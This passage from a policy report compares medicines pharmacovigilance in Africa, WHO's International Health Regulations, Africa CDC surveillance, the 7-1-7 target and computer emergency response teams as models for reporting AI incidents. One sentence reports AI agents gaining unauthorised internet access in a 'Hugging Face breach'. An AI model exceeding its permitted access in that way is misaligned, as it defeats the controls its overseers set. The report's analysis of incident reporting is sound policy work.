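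Nambasa, Gunter and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Empowering African Expertise*. From April 2021 to December 2023, the group analysed 48,294 reports on six vaccines. Ethiopia supplied 34.6% of them and Nigeria 30.3%, but Kenya only 4.7%. The group found no new safety signals and made nine recommendations, including educating patients and health workers.

It's hard to say how much this achieved. *The African Union Smart Safety Surveillance (AU-3S) Program Pilot*, by two Gates Foundation employees, McCarthy and Bhaskaran, states that African regulators could use African data to prove the vaccines safe for African patients. That claim is too strong, because the five countries have more than 450 million people and the pool held about one report for every 9,300 of them. Finding no signal in so few reports is reassuring about common, obvious reactions, but it is little evidence against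 rare ones that doctors can diagnose only with a brain scan. Several members of the joint group co-wrote *Empowering African Expertise*, so neither account is an independent evaluation.

The pilot did show that regulators from several countries could share and review reports for more than two and a half years without giving up any power. By December 2024, AU-3S had grown to 12 countries, adding the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Tanzania and Uganda. It now also covers products for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria and maternal health. Grand Challenges' *Regulatory Systems Strengthening* describes 25 countries as on track to take part by early 2026. A larger committee, AU-PRAC, is replacing the joint group.

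The Gambia was not one of the 12, and AU-3S would not have helped it much in 2022 because the programme then covered only COVID-19 vaccines. Gambian doctors had also already spotted the cluster but lacked a laboratory. AU-3S chooses new members partly on whether they already have a working safety system, which keeps poor data out of the pool but can leave the weakest regulators waiting longest.

### The African Medicines Agency and WHO's maturity levels

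The African Medicines Agency, based in Kigali, is due to take over the continental database that AU-3S is building. The African Union adopted the agency's treaty in 2019, but the agency began work only in October 2025. It inaugurated its technical committees on 26 October 2026, according to allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026). Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, ratified the treaty only that month, the 34th of the African Union's 55 members to do so, as Obinna (2026) reports in *Nigeria joins African Medicines Agency as 34th AU member state*.

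The agency helps national regulators share scientific work and train staff. Its director-general, Delese Mimi Darko, writes in *Building Africa's Pharmaceutical Future Starts With Regulation* (The New Times, 2026) that this does not replace them or remove national sovereignty. That should make it easier for the remaining 21 countries to join, but it also means the agency can't force a weak regulator to improve.

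Regulators can use WHO's maturity levels to decide whose work to trust. WHO assesses a national regulator against more than 250 indicators and places it on one of four levels. The figures below are from WHO's *Mozambique strengthens regulation of medicines and imported vaccines, boosting health protection* (August 2026).

| Level | Meaning | African countries |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Advanced performance and continuous improvement | None |
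| 3 | A stable, well-functioning and integrated system | Ten: Egypt, Ethiopia, Ghana, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Tanzania, Zimbabwe |
| 2 | A developing system that performs some essential functions | The rest are at level 1 or 2, or have no published level |
| 1 | Some elements of a system | As for level 2 |

WHO names only the regulators at levels 3 and 4, so outsiders can't easily tell how many African countries are at each lower level. A level also applies to particular products. South Africa's level, which WHO reconfirmed in August 2026, is for vaccines, and Mozambique's covers medicines and imported vaccines. A high level for vaccines is only indirect evidence that a regulator checks cough syrup well.

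### Relying on another regulator's review

Regulators call it reliance when one authority gives significant weight to another's assessment but remains responsible for its own decision. For example, CEPSA (2026), a southern African centre, reported in its newsletter that the European Medicines Agency's safety committee had recommended withdrawing levamisole, a drug against parasitic worms, from the EU market. A regulator in a country where worm infections are common could accept the European findings about the drug's risks without repeating the review, and still decide that its benefits were greater at home.

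Small regulators can save a great deal of work this way. The Gambian agency raised its number of registered medicines from 905 to 1,034 in the year after October 2022. At that pace it would need about 30 years to register the rest of the 5,000. No sensible reform would have a handful of assessors repeat work that better-equipped regulators have already done on the same products.

The danger is that all the regulators repeat the same mistake. Suppose twenty countries are considering a product with a serious hidden fault. A small regulator working alone would miss the fault half the time, while a well-staffed one would miss it one time in ten.

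| Arrangement | Average number of countries that approve it | Chance that all twenty approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Each small regulator reviews it alone | 10 | About one in a million |
| All rely on one well-staffed regulator | 2 | 10% |
| All rely on two, and approve only if both do | 0.2 | 1% |

Reliance protects far more people on average, even with a single reviewer. But one time in ten, the product goes on sale in all twenty countries without any regulator noticing the fault. When the twenty work alone, about half of them find the fault and can warn the others if they have a way to do so. Countries that rely on one review therefore need a shared reporting system more, because reports of harm may be the first sign that the review was wrong.

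A second reviewer helps a lot in this example, but the 1% is optimistic because it depends on the two reviewers making their mistakes independently. In practice, both may read the same file from the same manufacturer. Two AI regulators that both depend on a developer's own safety tests would have the same problem.

The Indian certificate was a poor basis for the Gambian importer to rely on, because it covered how the company ran its factory, not whether these four syrups were safe. Maiden said it made the syrups only for export, and Bastani and colleagues note that exported medicines may face weaker standards than those sold at home. The exporting country's regulator may also be reluctant to find fault with an industry that earns the country money. WHO's confidence in a regulator was no guarantee either, since it had praised India's drug regulator in 2017, according to Chemistry World.

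In October 2023 the Gambia changed its law so that medicines from countries with a "stringent regulatory authority" can skip registration. If the term has its usual WHO meaning, it covers mainly rich countries and not India, so Maiden's syrups would still have needed registration. The change saves the agency work, but it goes further than reliance, under which an agency still makes its own decision about each product.

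A member of the agency's board countered, in comments to Malagen, that registration makes importers supply batch numbers and certificates of analysis. That requirement is worth keeping even when another regulator has done the scientific review, because that regulator can't tell the Gambia whether the bottles in a particular shipment contain the medicine it assessed. For an AI system, the local authority would need to know which version of the model it was getting and whether anyone had tested that version in local languages.

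## Disease surveillance: the International Health Regulations and Africa CDC

Medicines regulators mostly share reports voluntarily, but governments have less choice about reporting disease outbreaks. The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries and require each of them to tell WHO about any outbreak that might become an international emergency, even if the report reduces its trade and tourism. An outbreak, like a faulty AI model, often threatens other countries besides the one that notices it first.

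The Regulations rest on a bargain in which countries report their outbreaks and other countries, in return, avoid needlessly damaging their trade. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* traces this bargain to an international conference on cholera in 1851. It failed badly with SARS, a severe respiratory disease. *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2007) recounts that officials in Guangdong told Beijing about unusual pneumonia cases in November 2002, but China did not tell WHO until February 2003. In 2005 WHO's members rewrote the Regulations to cover any event that could spread disease internationally.

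### How a government decides to notify WHO

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the full rules. A government must always report a case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by wild virus, or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, Annex 2 of the Regulations has four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
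2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

A government that answers yes to any two of the questions must notify WHO. It must always ask them about certain diseases, including cholera, Ebola and pneumonic plague, and about any other event of potential international concern, even if nobody knows the cause.

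The guidance makes it fairly easy to answer yes. An event counts as serious if the country needs outside help to investigate it, and as unusual if the cause is unknown. On that reading, the Gambia's cluster of kidney failure cases in July 2022 qualified before anyone had tested any syrup.

Under the fourth question, the prospect of travel or trade restrictions strengthens a government's duty to report, but it also gives the government its best reason not to.

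A government has 24 hours to notify WHO after assessing an event, and national officials are supposed to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. WHO should therefore hear of an urgent report within about three days of it reaching the capital. Local health workers must pass on what they know "immediately", but a deadline can't ensure that they recognise an outbreak.

Each country has a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. In Britain, this office gets the health ministry's approval before it notifies WHO of a disease on the mandatory list, according to the *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*. It must notify WHO within 24 hours after the case is confirmed, but may talk to WHO earlier if it strongly suspects the disease. The approval step lets a ministry worried about tourism delay the report, but it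 also makes it impossible for the ministry to disown the report later.

### When WHO hears from someone else first

WHO can act on news reports, rumours and information from other countries without waiting for the government concerned to report, but it must first ask that government to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. Other governments should also tell WHO, within 24 hours where practicable, if they find infected travellers or contaminated goods that point to a risk abroad.

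WHO gives limited protection to people who contact it directly. It normally shares the information it receives with governments, and it may keep a source confidential only where this is "duly justified". A doctor whose account contradicts her health ministry's may therefore hesitate to contact WHO. An AI hub that accepted reports from a company's engineers or a ministry's staff would need to offer a stronger promise of confidentiality.

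Governments that report get more protection. WHO generally doesn't circulate a country's notification to other governments until, for example, it confirms international spread, declares an emergency, or has evidence that the country can't contain the outbreak. WHO must consult the country first but doesn't need its consent. These rules give a government some time to investigate in private without letting it keep a spreading disease secret. The protection resembles a safe harbour for an AI developer, except that it delays publicity instead of limiting legal liability.

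WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, with advice from an expert committee. WHO can then recommend measures, but countries don't have to follow them, and WHO can't punish a government that hides an outbreak.

Patnaik (2026) reported in *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* that a laboratory worker in Russia had died of severe pneumonia. Think Global Health's *Russia's Suspected Plague Incident and the Limits of Disease Reporting* (2026) places the incident in Irkutsk, and an expert on the region sees it as evidence of gaps in international law. The Regulations cover events of any origin, including laboratory accidents. But WHO can only ask Russia for information and offer to help, and it has no right to send inspectors without Russia's agreement.

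### What changed in September 2025

Amendments to the Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. The deadlines and the four questions stayed the same. The main changes that affect reporting and response are these:

- A government "should", where previously it "may", keep WHO informed of an event it knows too little about to assess.
- If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" tell other countries what it knows. Previously it "may" have done so.
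- Annex 2 now specifically mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause.
- WHO can declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert than before.
- Each country must have a national authority to coordinate how it applies the Regulations.
- After declaring an emergency, WHO must work to remove barriers to fair access to vaccines, medicines and other health products.

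The first two changes are modest, since "should" is still weaker than "shall". The change on vaccines and medicines could matter more, because it gives countries a clearer idea of what they might gain from an international response. But it applies only after WHO has declared an emergency, and most outbreaks never reach that point.

The amended text applied to 182 of the 196 countries in the spring of 2026, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The United States and a few other countries formally rejected the amendments, mainly out of concern for national sovereignty, though South Centre (2025) considers the rejections misguided. Because of these rejections, WHO has to work with countries under different versions of the same rules. A network of AI regulators should expect the same problem whenever it updates its reporting duties.

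### Event-based surveillance and Africa CDC

Health ministries look for outbreaks in two ways. In indicator-based surveillance, the more traditional method, clinics count cases of listed diseases, and officials investigate when a count rises above its usual level. In event-based surveillance, officials look for anything unusual in news stories, rumours, calls to hotlines and reports from clinics.

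Counting cases of listed diseases shows trends but can't detect a disease that isn't on the list. Event-based surveillance can pick up unlisted diseases, as when health facilities in Wuhan reported clusters of severe pneumonia shortly before scientists identified the virus that causes COVID-19. It also produces false alarms, and it works best where people have phones and journalists cover local news. The EU's reporting duty for AI mostly resembles counting cases, because it relies on categories of harm that legislators chose in advance.

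In *Evaluating event-based surveillance capacity in Africa*, Tetuh, Salyer and colleagues (2023) found that at least 34 African Union members had some form of event-based surveillance, most commonly a hotline. Systems that rely on people in the community were the least common, and no country had reached the best level on the scorecard.

The African Union's public health agency, Africa CDC, conducts disease surveillance for the whole continent from Addis Ababa. It also has a centre to support the countries in each of Africa's five regions, such as the one in Zambia for southern Africa. The agency's event management system, described in *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC* (Mercy, Salyer and colleagues, 2024), runs on free software that health ministries in 48 African countries already use for other data.

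The work has five steps. Staff scan the media, partly through a WHO service that gathers news articles, and follow WhatsApp groups. They discard duplicates and irrelevant reports, then check the rest with official sources. If a signal is confirmed, they classify it as an event and assess its risk. Finally, they alert colleagues and include the event in a weekly report for governments and partners.

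| | June to December 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff entering events | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Events recorded | 93 | 126 | 197 |
| Signals that proved real | 95% | 86% | 90% |
| Events detected within 7 days of starting | 16% | 29% | 41% |
| Events verified within 24 hours of detection | 22% | 44% | 71% |
| Events with an alert within 24 hours of verification | 10% | 36% | 73% |
| Events with an Africa CDC response within 7 days of notification | 2% | 8% | 12% |

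Eight people recorded 197 events in a year, which is impressive. Some of the improvement in speed, however, probably reflects better record-keeping. For 53 of the 93 events in 2020, staff did not record when Africa CDC detected them, so these could not count as timely. Of the 40 events with a date, 15 (38%) met the seven-day target, close to the 41% for 2022, when every event had a date.

The low response figures are unreliable for the same reason. Africa CDC's records lacked a response date for more than four in five events, and Mercy and colleagues can't tell whether staff didn't respond or responded without recording it.

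The high share of signals that proved real may mean that staff are recording mainly what is already well known, since a system that looks for rumours should turn up plenty of false ones. An outbreak the government denies may also be difficult to confirm through official sources.

By the end of 2023, six countries had adapted the software for their own use: Eswatini, Lesotho, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Uganda and Zambia. They changed it to record events by district instead of by country. Some also wanted to track delays as they happened, and Africa CDC then added that feature to its own version.

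AI regulators could copy much of this cheaply. A few people with free software could scan the news in many languages for AI failures and send every regulator a weekly list, without needing a new law to start. But they would find only failures that someone had noticed and talked about.

### The 7-1-7 target

In 2021 a group of public health specialists proposed that a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its start, notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. That authority is usually domestic, so notifying it is different from notifying WHO.

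*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events between 2018 and 2022 in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda. Officials reconstructed the dates from their records and then met to agree on what had caused delays. An early response consisted of seven actions, including an investigation, a laboratory confirmation and advice to the public.

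Of the 41 events, 54% met the target for detection, 71% for notification and 49% for response. Only 27% met all three. Results varied greatly by disease:

| Type of event | Events | Median days to detect | Median days to respond | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Diseases that vaccines prevent | 10 | 16 | 31 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
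| Diseases from food or water | 5 | 1 | 17 | 0 |
| Diseases that insects and similar carriers spread | 5 | 38 | 4 | 1 |
| Others, such as chemical poisoning | 4 | 2 | 7 | 1 |

Detection worked best for frightening diseases. Measles and yellow fever are familiar in many of these places, and a gradual rise in cases is easier to overlook than a patient with a haemorrhagic fever. One event went undetected for 157 days.

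The causes of delay differed at each step. Of the detection problems, 61% arose in clinics or communities, and the most common was that health workers didn't suspect the disease. Notification problems arose most often at the district or state level, where the person who knew about the event sometimes didn't tell the right authority. Slow responses were most often due to a lack of money or other resources. Nigeria reduced this delay by setting up a fund for early investigations, after which the median time to respond fell from six days to two.

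Countries chose the events that Bochner and colleagues studied, so the sample wasn't random. They picked events that represented their main risks and had enough records, and officials were judging their own institutions. The true performance may well be worse, since an undetected outbreak has no records.

The 7-1-7 standard has spread since then. WHO included it in the programme of work it published in 2025, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, which covers Thailand in 2024 and 2025. Liberia applied the standard to events from January 2024 to June 2025, as *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* describes.

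Uganda had the best recent result, in a 2026 cross-border outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus. *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness* reports that Uganda took six days to detect the outbreak, one to notify and two to complete the early response. Uganda has had many outbreaks of this kind, so its health workers know what to look for, and a country doing as well with measles would be more surprising and more reassuring.

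Nearly half of the 41 events had missed a seven-day target. In October 2026, WHO (2026) set the far more ambitious goal that by 2030 every country should be able to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours.

A similar standard would be useful for AI because it would show whether a provider was slow to detect an incident or slow to report it. In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have met the detection target, since one of its teams noticed the agents' unauthorised internet access within days. But it took about seven weeks to tell the European Commission, against a target of one day. For many AI failures, the starting date would be harder to find. It might be the day the provider updated the model, and a regulator would have to ask the provider for that date.

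### Why a government might keep quiet

Better surveillance doesn't help if a government has good reasons to hide what it finds. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food. Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism, far more than the epidemic cost it in health and productivity. An outbreak can also hurt the economies of other countries. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites an industry report that tourism fell throughout Africa after Ebola.

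Malani and Laxminarayan model the decision as a game between a country with an outbreak, its trading partners and WHO. If the country reports, WHO sends help that makes a full epidemic less likely, and the trading partners impose restrictions to protect themselves. If it keeps quiet, it gets neither the help nor the restrictions. The country gains from reporting as long as

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

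S is the cost of the restrictions, and y is what an epidemic would cost the country. The chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic is p(0) without help and p(c) with it.

Suppose an epidemic would cost a country $1 billion, and medical help would cut the chance of one from 40% to 10%. The help is worth $300 million, so the country gains by reporting if the resulting restrictions would cost it less than that. If they would cost $500 million, it does better to stay silent. More medical help wouldn't change this, because even removing all the risk would be worth only $400 million. The calculation leaves out people who would fall ill abroad, so silence can be best for the country even when it is disastrous for its neighbours.

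Restrictions also weaken a country's incentive to look for outbreaks. If restrictions cost $200 million, the country gains a net $100 million from each outbreak it finds and reports. With a 5% chance of an outbreak each year, perfect surveillance is worth $5 million a year. If the cost of restrictions rises to $250 million, the country should still report what it finds, but surveillance is worth only half as much.

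In the model, a more accurate test can reduce reporting, because trading partners react more strongly to a positive result they trust and worry less about countries that report nothing. Restrictions based on suspicion can increase reporting, because a country already under restrictions has less to lose by admitting an outbreak. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) uses a later version of the model and finds that informal sources such as rumours are less likely than better tests to discourage disclosure. This finding supports WHO's right to use informal sources.

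*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) tests whether incentives affect reporting, using data on meningitis from 54 African countries, where the incentives changed twice. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that many could not afford, and its officials reportedly focused on travellers from countries with meningitis. This gave governments a reason to hide cases. They gained a reason to report them in 1996, when an international group began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show they had an epidemic.

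Reporting changed as the model predicts. Under the Saudi rules, about 5% more of the countries, or between two and three, stopped reporting cases each year compared with the earlier trend. Once countries had to report cases to get vaccine, the trend reversed, and about 6% more countries reported each year. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, did not change significantly.

The fall was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the 21 countries with a long history of the disease. If a country in the belt had suddenly reported no cases, nobody would have believed it. The total number of reported cases didn't fall significantly, which fits the idea that the countries that stopped reporting were those with small outbreaks.

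This is good evidence that incentives matter, but it has weaknesses. The fall under the Saudi rules is only weakly significant when measured against the trend for measles. WHO also standardised meningitis reporting at about the time the vaccine scheme began, which may explain part of the rise. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, but the rise was larger outside it. They acknowledge that this kind of study can't prove cause and effect.

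### Omicron: a country that reported anyway

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus that scientists there and in Botswana had found. Two days later, WHO named it Omicron and Britain suspended flights from six southern African countries. On 29 November, the United States restricted travel from eight countries, including several that had reported no cases. Dutch officials then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had reached Europe before South Africa's report.

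The other countries behaved as the model predicts, but South Africa did not. Nobody could realistically have contained Omicron, so outside help would have done little to prevent an epidemic. South Africa had also just asked vaccine manufacturers to delay deliveries because it had more doses than people willing to take them. The model predicts that a country with so little to gain would keep quiet if it expected any restrictions. South Africa had reason to expect them, since Britain had lifted its previous restrictions on the country only that October.

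One explanation is that the model treats a country as a single decision-maker. In South Africa, scientists in universities and public laboratories found the variant, and they routinely shared genetic data with colleagues abroad, so the government could hardly have kept the variant secret. The model also covers only one outbreak, while a real government has to consider whether others will believe it next time.

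The restrictions don't seem to have stopped South African scientists from reporting new variants. They announced two more in April 2022, though by then most countries had dropped travel bans, so the scientists had less to fear. Bans are more likely to deter a country where the government controls the only laboratory, but this effect is hard to measure because nobody can count the reports that such governments withhold.

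The Regulations are supposed to limit these reactions. According to Resolve to Save Lives' *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States* (2026), restrictions on travel and trade must be no stricter than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well, and a country that significantly interferes with traffic must inform WHO within 48 hours. In 2021, governments imposed blanket bans against WHO's advice. Britain dropped its restrictions on 15 December and the United States on 31 December, when Omicron was already spreading quickly in both countries.

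Resources' *The right combination of carrots and sticks* suggests that basing restrictions on the size of an outbreak when it is reported would reward countries for reporting early. That would have been difficult with Omicron, because nobody knew how far it had spread when it was reported.

A government that reports an AI failure also takes a risk, because the provider might withdraw its product from the country or the report might embarrass a ministry that bought the system. A hub could encourage reporting by giving the first country to report help it can't easily get alone, such as engineers to investigate the failure or direct access to the provider. The meningitis vaccine scheme suggests that such help works best as an incentive when a country has to report to get it.

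### Funding cuts and the American withdrawal

The United States, which had been WHO's largest funder, announced in January 2025 that it would leave the organization, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In May 2025 WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than WHO had originally proposed. USAID, the American aid agency, had paid for disease surveillance in many poorer countries, but it ceased operations in July 2025.

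Laboratories were among the first affected. In March 2025 WHO's director-general warned that a network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories faced imminent closure because the United States had been its only funder. The five-country study had already found that countries were slow to detect such diseases.

The American withdrawal from WHO also complicates the law. A country can be a party to the Regulations without being a member of WHO, but WHO has few ways to enforce them, even against its members. If the United States and WHO share less information, each will learn later of outbreaks the other has found.

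Africa CDC is somewhat less exposed because it built its event system on free software with initial funding from the African Union, though it still relies on WHO's news service for some signals. Uganda's quick response in 2026 shows that a well-prepared country could still perform well after the cuts, but it provides little evidence about countries that were slow before them.

The cuts may also make governments less willing to report. In the example above, help was worth $300 million because it cut the chance of an epidemic from 40% to 10%. If WHO could afford only enough help to cut it to 25%, the help would be worth $150 million, and a country facing $200 million in restrictions would be better off not reporting. The effect would be hard to see in WHO's records because an unreported outbreak looks the same there as no outbreak.

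## Computer emergency response teams

A computer emergency response team, or CERT, helps an organisation stop an attack on its computers and repair the damage. A national CERT does this for a whole country, sends out early warnings, and responds when a foreign team asks for help. ThaiCERT, which relayed OpenAI's account of the July 2026 breach, is a national CERT. Many teams call themselves CSIRTs or CIRTs instead because Carnegie Mellon University owns CERT as a trademark. These teams began sharing warnings without a treaty like the one under which health ministries report outbreaks, and most of what they share across borders is still voluntary.

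### From the Morris worm to a worldwide forum

On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a self-copying program from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within 24 hours it had reached about 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, according to *The Morris Worm*, an anniversary account. Students at Berkeley noticed it and sent a warning across the network. A computer scientist at a nearby government laboratory found strange files on his machine and contacted the students, whom he knew, to confirm the attack, as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *1988 Morris worm* recounts. Sites without such contacts had to work out what was happening alone. FIRST, the international forum for computer emergency response teams, describes the response as uncoordinated, with much duplicated work and conflicting solutions.

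Weeks later, Carnegie Mellon set up the first CERT with money from the US defence department. William Scherlis, who was involved, told Communications of the ACM that the idea was to let institutions safely share information they might not want to make public. Other teams followed, each with its own funding and rules, and they struggled with differences in language, time zone and technical standards. After another worm in October 1989, they decided they needed a common forum, and in 1990 they founded FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams.

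FIRST can't tell a member how to handle an incident, but it controls who joins. Under the process in FIRST (2017), a candidate team finds two existing members to sponsor it, and one of them visits to see how the team works. The other members can then raise concerns before the board votes. *FIRST Site Visit Documents Overview* (Ruefle, Rajnovic and colleagues, 2020) explains that the visit is partly to check that the team will protect the data it receives.

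Sponsorship gives members some reason to trust an unfamiliar team, since a team they already know has inspected it. Sponsorship is harder to get for a team from a country where nobody knows a member. FIRST has tried to offset this by paying for up to four new teams with national responsibilities to take part each year. FIRST had 387 member teams in 83 countries in 2017 and more than 837 in 115 countries by March 2026, SecurityBrief UK reported.

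A non-governmental forum is still subject to the laws of the country where it is based. FIRST, an American non-profit, suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of US export restrictions, and suspended its members from Russia and Belarus in 2022. A hub for AI incidents could face similar pressure if it were based in the United States or China, the countries whose developers it would most need to hear from.

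### The African countries without a team

Regional forums link neighbouring teams. The African forum, AfricaCERT, coordinates responses within the continent and with other continents, and trains new teams. According to *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (Dominioni and Hinkel, 2025), it can also deal with an attack on an African network when nobody else is available. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2024) credits FIRST and AfricaCERT with helping the number of African teams grow quickly.

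ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, counted 18 African countries with national teams in 2018. Dominioni and Hinkel's list for August 2025 includes 32 of Africa's 54 countries, or 59%, compared with 96% of countries in Europe and 87% in Asia. The 22 African countries not on the list were Angola, Burundi, Cabo Verde, the Central African Republic, Chad, Comoros, both Congos, Equatorial Guinea, Eritrea, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Lesotho, Liberia, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritania, Niger, São Tomé and Príncipe, Senegal and Zimbabwe.

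Lesotho has since launched an interim team in July 2026 (Lesotho News Agency, *MICSTI Launches Cybersecurity Incident Response Team*, 2026). The list may also have included Somalia too early, since its government opened what it called the country's first national centre only in March 2026 (National Communications Authority, *Somalia launches national cybersecurity response center SOMCIRT*, 2026).

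These countries don't seem to have lacked outside advice. ITU's *National CIRT* lists 18 of the 22 among the countries whose readiness for a team the agency has assessed. Running a team takes a permanent budget and staff who could often earn more elsewhere. AI regulators in the same countries will probably have the same difficulty with funding and staffing.

### How teams share information without full trust

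A team that passes on a victim's details needs to know how widely they will be shared, so teams use the Traffic Light Protocol. The sender marks the message with a colour that determines who else may see it. FIRST maintains the protocol and released version 2.0 in August 2022.

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the named recipients, such as the people in a meeting |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
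| AMBER | The same, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider community, but not the public |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires recipients to get the sender's explicit permission before sharing information more widely than its label allows. If the sender doesn't define the "community" for the GREEN label, it means everyone who works in cyber defence, according to doc.surf's *Traffic Light Protocol*.

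The labels work because they are easy to understand and people can use them without a lawyer. But following them is only a promise. A team that breaks it may stop receiving information, and a label doesn't override a court order or a freedom of information law. AI regulators could adopt the five labels now to settle whether a Kenyan official may show a Ghanaian report to a colleague, but this would not reassure a company that fears a prosecutor will read the report.

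Teams also exchange data that computers can read. If an attacker uses a particular internet address or malicious file, one team can publish the address or the file's digital fingerprint, and other teams' software can start blocking it within minutes. STIX is a common format for describing such data, TAXII is a way of sending it, and many national teams use a free platform called MISP. This greatly helps small teams because nobody has to read each warning. Few AI failures would be as easy to describe in a form that software can check. A regulator could circulate a prompt that makes a model produce dangerous instructions, and others could test it automatically, but a hiring tool that rejects mothers has no similar fingerprint to share.

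People who share warnings also need to know that they are referring to the same flaw. The CVE programme (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known software flaw a number, which vendors, researchers and national teams then use in their warnings. When two groups independently found the Heartbleed flaw in 2014, it was given two numbers, and one had to be withdrawn. In a podcast that FIRST published in July 2026, an American official said that the organisations allowed to issue numbers had grown from 26 to more than 500. This lets the programme keep a single list without one office assigning every number, but AI regulators have no equivalent system.

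Publishing a flaw before a fix exists helps attackers. In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, and both keep the flaw secret until the vendor has a fix. This period of secrecy is called an embargo. A national team may act as go-between, especially if many vendors use the same faulty code. Embargoes usually have a time limit, because a vendor that could keep a flaw secret forever might never fix it. Carnegie Mellon's CERT normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero allows 90.

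### One flaw, from finder to national teams

Log4j is a free program that keeps a record of what other software does. Programmers had built it into thousands of products, often without their customers knowing. In 2021 an engineer found that anyone could take over a server by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. Sometimes typing the line into a chat window was enough.

| Date in 2021 | Event |
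|---|---|
| 24 November | Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, privately tells the Apache Software Foundation, whose volunteers maintain Log4j |
| 26 November | Apache reserves a number for the flaw, CVE-2021-44228 |
| 1 December | The earliest attack that the internet company Cloudflare later found in its records |
| 9 December | Working attack code appears online |
| 10 December | Apache announces a fix |
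| 11 December | Germany's cybersecurity agency issues its highest level of warning |
| 14 December | Apache discloses that the first fix was incomplete |
| 22 December | Agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand publish joint advice |

Chen and Apache did roughly what they were supposed to do, but the embargo still failed. Apache's volunteers develop their software in public, so an attentive outsider could have seen them working on the fix. Most national teams had to start from the public announcement, like everyone else.

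Their main difficulty then was finding out who had Log4j. A hospital knows which products it has bought but not what the vendors built into them. The Dutch national team put a list of affected products on a public website, and vendors, researchers and other teams added to it. A small team could look up a product there instead of writing to hundreds of vendors. Of all the useful responses, this probably took the fewest resources. An AI hub could keep a similar list of the products built on each model.

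Official involvement can also be less helpful, as China's response shows. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required vendors to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. The ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly reported the Log4j flaw to it. Companies elsewhere worry about such rules because a government that learns of an unfixed flaw can use it for spying.

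### The EU's compulsory reports

Two EU laws now make parts of this system compulsory. The NIS2 directive covers larger organisations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health. The Cyber Resilience Act covers manufacturers of hardware and software, who have had to report since 11 September 2026. It also covers organisations that support open-source software, though to a lesser extent, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

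| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The organisation that suffers the incident | The product's manufacturer |
| What they report | Incidents that cause, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | Flaws that attackers are already using, and severe incidents that affect a product's security |
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 24 hours after becoming aware |
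| Fuller report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | For a flaw, 14 days after a fix or workaround is available; for an incident, one month after the fuller report |
| Where reports come together | The national team or authority, which sends ENISA a summary every three months | One platform, which delivers each report to a national team and ENISA simultaneously |
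| What comes back | A reply within 24 hours if possible, with advice on request | Trend reports from ENISA, and entries in a public database once flaws are fixed |

The staged deadlines avoid a weakness of California's AI law, which makes a developer analyse an incident before it knows whether to report it. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't need a complete analysis. The manufacturer only has to indicate that it has a reportable event and which member states the product is sold in, so regulators hear about the problem while the company is still investigating. The reply that NIS2 promises within a day is also valuable, because a victim in the middle of an attack gets something in return for reporting it.

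Neither law was written for AI. If attackers exploit a security flaw in a program that contains an AI model, the manufacturer has to report it, but neither law is likely to apply if the model gives dangerous medical advice without being attacked.

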